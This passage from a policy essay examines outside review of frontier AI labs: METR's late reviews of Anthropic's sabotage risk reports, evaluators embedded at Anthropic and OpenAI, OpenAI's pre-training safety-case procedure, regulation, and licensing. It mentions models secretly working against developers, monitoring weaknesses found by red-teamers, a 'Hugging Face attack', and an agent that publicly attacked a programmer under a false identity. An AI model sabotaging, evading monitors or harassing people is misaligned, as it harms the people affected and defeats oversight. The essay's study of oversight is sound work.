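METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also tend to arrive late. In these reports Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the risk that two Claude models might secretly work against people's interests. It appeared in October, after both models were in use. METR (2026) published its review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, five weeks after Anthropic released the model.

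Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the sabotage report, so METR saw evidence that the public didn't. METR also used its own measurements of what the model could do. On 3 March, before the review appeared, Anthropic sent METR a revised report, and METR expected the public version to change to match. So outside review can improve the written justification, even if it comes too late to affect the release.

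METR also made a more serious criticism, of Anthropic's argument in February that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This is a judgement on the argument, and the conclusion could still be true. But in the procedure that the tenant needs, an office that couldn't support its conclusion would have to keep paying her. METR published the review on 8 May, after customers had been using the model for three months.

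The timing didn't improve much with Anthropic's August report, which METR reviewed in two parts, on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic has a trust that can request an outside review of these reports, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust hadn't done so for this one.

METR also tests some models before release. It published the summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model. METR could have warned Anthropic privately before the launch, but other outsiders couldn't read the results in time to object.

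### Outsiders inside the companies

Evaluators embedded in AI companies could find problems earlier. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring them into the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Anthropic has since given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the access that its own risk assessors have. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove certain narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can dispute the removals in public. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture (their internal design). Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons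 in Anthropic's August report, but needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR has similar access, but a bank can't choose its inspectors, and they work for an authority that can order the bank to change its behaviour. None of the rights Reuters lists would let METR delay a release. Even inspectors with legal powers can grow too close to the people they watch. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who told him that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks before the financial crisis.

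OpenAI's agreements, which it signed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, are narrower. Mowshowitz sets out the terms as thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months. OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
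| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Covers that run only. The two sides haven't agreed the scope of a further assessment |
| Transluce | Check the quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

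These are useful projects, but Mowshowitz points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to.

Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. That makes sense when an employee offers reassurance, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's admission out of the report if Apollo can't otherwise establish it. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

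Employees may also hesitate to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the design of its models. They dispute the company's account, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell from the public statements who is right. But an evaluator who relies on interviews will learn less if staff think they could lose their jobs over a conversation.

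### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI has proposed moving its own checks to an earlier stage. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case (an assurance case about safety), before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In such a run, the developer trains one of its most capable models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

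*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already suggested that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release. An earlier check makes sense because a review just before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing.

OpenAI's guidelines would give objections inside the company more force. Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the steps:

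1. The training team writes the safety case, which covers the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case. Any of them can veto the run.
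4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a fixed time, the run pauses automatically. A new problem that undermines the case also triggers plans to pause every run that depends on it.

Under this procedure, the two employees who emailed their executives before the attack could have put their worries in a dissent report and received a written reply. The automatic pause is also a good rule, since the company can't keep training by ignoring an alarm. But everyone who can refuse to let a run continue works for the company. OpenAI would let auditors check the case and publish the results of incident investigations afterwards, but the guidelines give outsiders no period in which to object before a run continues.

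*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) places AI safety cases in the tradition of safety-critical industries. In British nuclear power, for example, an operator has to satisfy a public regulator that can refuse to let it start a reactor. OpenAI describes safety cases of that standard as a long-term aim, because models gain new abilities as they improve, which makes them hard to assess. In November it said that its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal safety group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. It also said it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. Outsiders still can't demand such a delay, although an internal review can lead to one.

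### What the rules require

Governments have done little to change this. At the White House on 29 September, six companies signed an accord promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The accord is voluntary. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. A company can therefore apparently count assessors it has chosen itself towards those commitments.

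Other rules and proposals deal with different parts of the problem:

| Rule | What it asks for | Could an outside reviewer stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord (2026) | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator | Only if the company agrees |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Outside evaluation of the models with the gravest risks, unless the model closely resembles a safe one or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator | No. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |
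| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (2025) | Published safety policies, and disclosure of how far outside evaluators were involved | No |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Optional certification by private bodies that the attorney general approves, which would help developers defend themselves in some lawsuits | No |
| California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | A public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct | No |

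The EU code comes closest to requiring a check before release, but it lets the developer choose the evaluator. Signing the code is also voluntary, although the AI Act behind it is binding. SB 813 would have put the state between the developer and the certifier, as Sarbanes-Oxley put independent directors between managers and auditors, but a developer could still have looked for the most lenient certifier on the approved list. AB 1405 addressed auditors' conduct and didn't itself require anyone to commission an audit.

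These rules also focus less on training than on release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI complies with the Californian and EU laws, applies risk assessments to models the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

Courts can act after a developer has trained or released a system. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A large penalty might make other developers more careful, but it would come long after the decisions it punished.

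### Secrets, security and competition

Developers have serious reasons not to announce a training run publicly and invite objections. A safety case may explain how to get around a monitoring system or what a model can do to a computer network. In October, METR described a three-week exercise in which one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Publishing the details before OpenAI fixed those weaknesses could have helped attackers.

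Every organisation that holds a developer's secrets, including a reviewer, is another possible target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

A public window could also help competitors, who could study the published case for design ideas or file weak objections to delay a rival's product. If only one developer waited, the others could overtake it.

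Most of these concerns are reasons to keep the evidence confidential, but a reviewer can still examine it and publish only the conclusions. METR's agreement with Anthropic already works roughly like this. A procedure could give a small group of approved reviewers a short period to object before a run, and publish their objections once the developer has fixed the weakness. Outside researchers could report problems privately to the same group. Frenkel and colleagues describe researchers who found that they could read OpenAI employees' internal messages. Nobody was required to answer these researchers, and they say the company at first disregarded their warnings.

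Requiring every large developer to wait equally long would remove most of the competitive disadvantage. The wait could also be short if reviewers began work while the developer was still testing. A company that invites reviewers only after it has set a release date will find any review disruptive.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with because some are relevant to safety. Developers have been able to monitor many models partly because the models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned about new designs that might make models more capable but harder to understand or control. Architecture is also among the subjects METR can't see at Anthropic. If a safety claim depends on the design, a reviewer who can't examine the design should call the claim undecidable, as Zhao's auditor would, rather than cautiously approve it.

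A public inspector with a legal duty of secrecy could see more than a private group, since developers couldn't so easily object that the inspector might leak. But outsiders would have to trust the inspector's conclusions without seeing the evidence, so it matters more who appoints and pays the reviewer when the review is confidential.

### Licensing AI before anyone can sell it

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, propose that providers should need a licence from a public authority before they can legally sell a high-risk AI system. To get one, a provider would have to show in a written justification that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. At present, someone who objects to an AI system usually has to prove that it is harmful or unlawful. Licensing would move the burden of proof to the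 provider, which has most of the evidence.

They argue that fines and lawsuits come too late and that a rich company can treat a small fine as a cost of business. Banning a popular product after its release can also hurt people who rely on it. When Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, in 2023, some users were distressed to lose it. They think the authority was right to act, but that a check before release would have avoided the choice between the harm of leaving the product available and the harm of removing it.

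Licensing would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices and expand gradually. It could first cover systems that affect more than a million people. Licence fees could pay for the regulator's staff. Licences would supplement later audits and lawsuits.

Their proposal covers the sale of AI systems, so it wouldn't have applied to the internal tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A licence would have to cover dangerous training runs and internal use as well. A licence also needs an identifiable holder. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw that publicly attacked a volunteer programmer after he rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person who ran it, so a licensing agency couldn't have taken away that person's licence.

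The strongest objection to licensing is that nobody can yet measure safety well enough. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about a model outside the test settings. A strict agency might therefore refuse every application, while a lenient one would officially approve models on weak evidence. For this reason, a licence should not be treated as proof that a model is safe. But a developer that releases a model without a licence relies on the same weak tests, and it judges the results itself while standing to profit from the release. An agency could issue limited licences, for example by allowing a model to run only without internet access while reviewers collect more evidence.

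OpenAI has since proposed something similar for the whole industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary published on 1 December, developers would have to show that adequate safeguards were in place before building models that exceed an agreed capability limit. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be and how a developer would pass the check.

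Malgieri and Pasquale propose publishing the justification or a summary of the results, which would help outsiders contest a licence. To give outsiders a say before it decided on a licence, the agency would have to publish a summary without the sensitive details and answer their objections first. It could also follow Gujarat's example by charging every developer a fee, assigning reviewers itself, and having a second team repeat some of the work. It could use its legal powers to get access to the evidence. But its reviewers would probably need AI to read millions of pages of agents' logs, and they might have to rent that AI from one of the companies they were reviewing.
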